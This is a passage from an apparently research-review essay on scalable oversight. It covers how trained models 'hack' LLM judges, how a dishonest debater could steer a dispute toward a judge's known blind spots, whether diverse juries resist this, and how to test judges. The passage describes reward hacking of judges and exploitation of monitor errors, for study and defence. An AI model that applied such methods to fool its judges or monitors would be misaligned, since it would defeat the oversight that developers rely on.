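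All of this concerned mathematics, where the judge can try to work out the answer. Persuasive but wrong arguments may be harder to resist on questions that involve values or have no definite answer.

### The judge's ability or the gap?

If judge hacking depends on the gap between the judge and the model it judges, every improvement in the delegate calls for a better judge. If it depends mostly on the judge's own ability, a good enough judge might last for several generations of delegates. Wang (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*

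Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, to solve school arithmetic problems, and rewarded them when a judge found their answers convincing. The study used eight judges in twelve pairings of model and judge, with no critics. The judges accepted more answers as training went on, but the models didn't clearly get better at new problems. One 3-billion-parameter judge went from accepting 57% of the smaller model's answers to accepting 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Even a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

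Wang compared the judges by what share of their initial ability to reject wrong answers they lost. A judge that rejects 80% of wrong answers at first and only 20% later has lost three quarters of that ability. The loss levelled off at between 37% and 99%, depending on the judge. It tended to be smaller for judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training began (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

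The size of the judge's lead over the model it was judging did not predict how quickly the judge lost its ability. In one comparison Wang planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead lost half its ability 3.5 times sooner. If the lead determined the speed of the loss, that judge should have taken at least as long as the other.

This is some evidence that the judge's own ability matters more, but Wang had too few pairings (twelve) to distinguish the explanations statistically. In all but one pairing, the judge was at least as large as the model it judged, so the study provides little evidence about a weak judge overseeing a much stronger delegate. The models were also tiny by current standards.

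Wang's study does show that size is a poor guide to choosing a judge. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each from a different developer, lost between 37% and 85% of their ability against the same model. Wang also tried to use measurements taken before training to predict how well new judges would hold up, but the result was inconclusive. For now, a developer probably has to train a model against a judge to find out how well the judge holds up.

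### Would a jury be harder to fool?

A judge's errors are most dangerous when a debater can predict them. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues show in a theoretical paper that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and they argue that diverse juries might reduce this risk.

Suppose a judge gets 95% of small questions right. If the errors are random, the manager can ask each question three times and take the majority answer, which will be right 99.3% of the time. If the judge always gets the same 5% of questions wrong, asking again doesn't help. A debater that knows which questions those are can steer the dispute to one of them and win every time.

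Three judges with unrelated blind spots would give the wrong majority answer on only 0.7% of questions, but a debater that can choose among 1,000 questions would still find about seven that the majority would get wrong. Real judges' blind spots also overlap, as Kohli's tests of nine models showed.

Carro and colleagues formed human voting panels after the experiment by combining the answers of people in the other groups. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 45.8% and 65.3% when they weighted each vote by the voter's confidence. In the groups whose members talked to one another after the debate, accuracy was about the same before the discussion (63.0%) and after it (62.2%).

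Panels of copies of one model, Claude Sonnet 4, did poorly. Each panel mixed judges told to hold a true general belief with judges told to hold a false one. Voting in panels of three raised accuracy from 50.5% to 53.8%, which was not a significant gain. When the judges had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

Diversity helped when the panel discussed the case. In seven-judge panels that combined different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while in panels of identical models it fell slightly. Judges in the minority also behaved differently:

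| Seven-judge panel | Minority judges who gave up the right answer | Minority judges who gave up the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Different models and personas | 11.1% | 27.8% |

These results fit the idea that a jury needs diversity more than size. They don't show whether the different models or the different personas were responsible, and Carro and colleagues didn't test voting by diverse panels. More importantly, their debaters argued for fixed statements and couldn't search for questions that the whole jury would get wrong. A trained debater might search for such questions, so a jury's average accuracy isn't enough to show that it is safe to rely on.

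### Testing a judge in advance

Most of the abilities a judge needs can be tested on old cases with known answers. The same tests work for a person, a model or a jury.

| What the judge should do | Test | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Take account of each agent's interests | Swap the descriptions of what the agents want | An admission counts for no more when it harms the agent making it |
| Read silence correctly | Withhold a log when the agent must have one, and when the server may have failed | The verdict is the same in both cases |
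| Check small claims | Ask questions from the last step of real disputes | The judge repeatedly gets the same kind of question wrong |
| Ignore irrelevant features | Change the order, length or wording but keep the evidence | The verdict changes |
| Know when it may be wrong | Compare its confidence with its accuracy | Confident verdicts are no more accurate than others |
| Hold up during training | Train agents against it on problems with known answers | It accepts more answers, but no more of them are right |

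The test of small claims needs many questions. If a judge answers 300 in a row correctly, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate on questions of that kind is below 1%. Even an error rate just under 1% may be too high for Li and colleagues' protocol, in which an honest delegate has to survive hundreds of runs.

A random sample of questions won't reveal the rare ones that the judge gets wrong and a dishonest debater would seek out. The developer should therefore reward an agent for finding such questions, and see how many it finds. If it keeps finding the same kind, asking the judge more times won't help, but adding a different judge might.

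It is easier to test whether irrelevant features sway a model than whether they sway a person, because a model can judge two versions of the same debate without remembering the first. With people, each version has to be shown to a separate group. Liu and colleagues needed 369 participants to measure one average effect to within about six points either way.

The training test has to continue for as long as agents train against the judge, because a judge that starts out reliable may not stay that way. For the payment service, the developer could mix in old versions with faults she planted herself, and leave the judge's verdicts on them out of the reward. If the judge starts to pass more of those faults, she should stop training against it, even if the debates seem to be improving.
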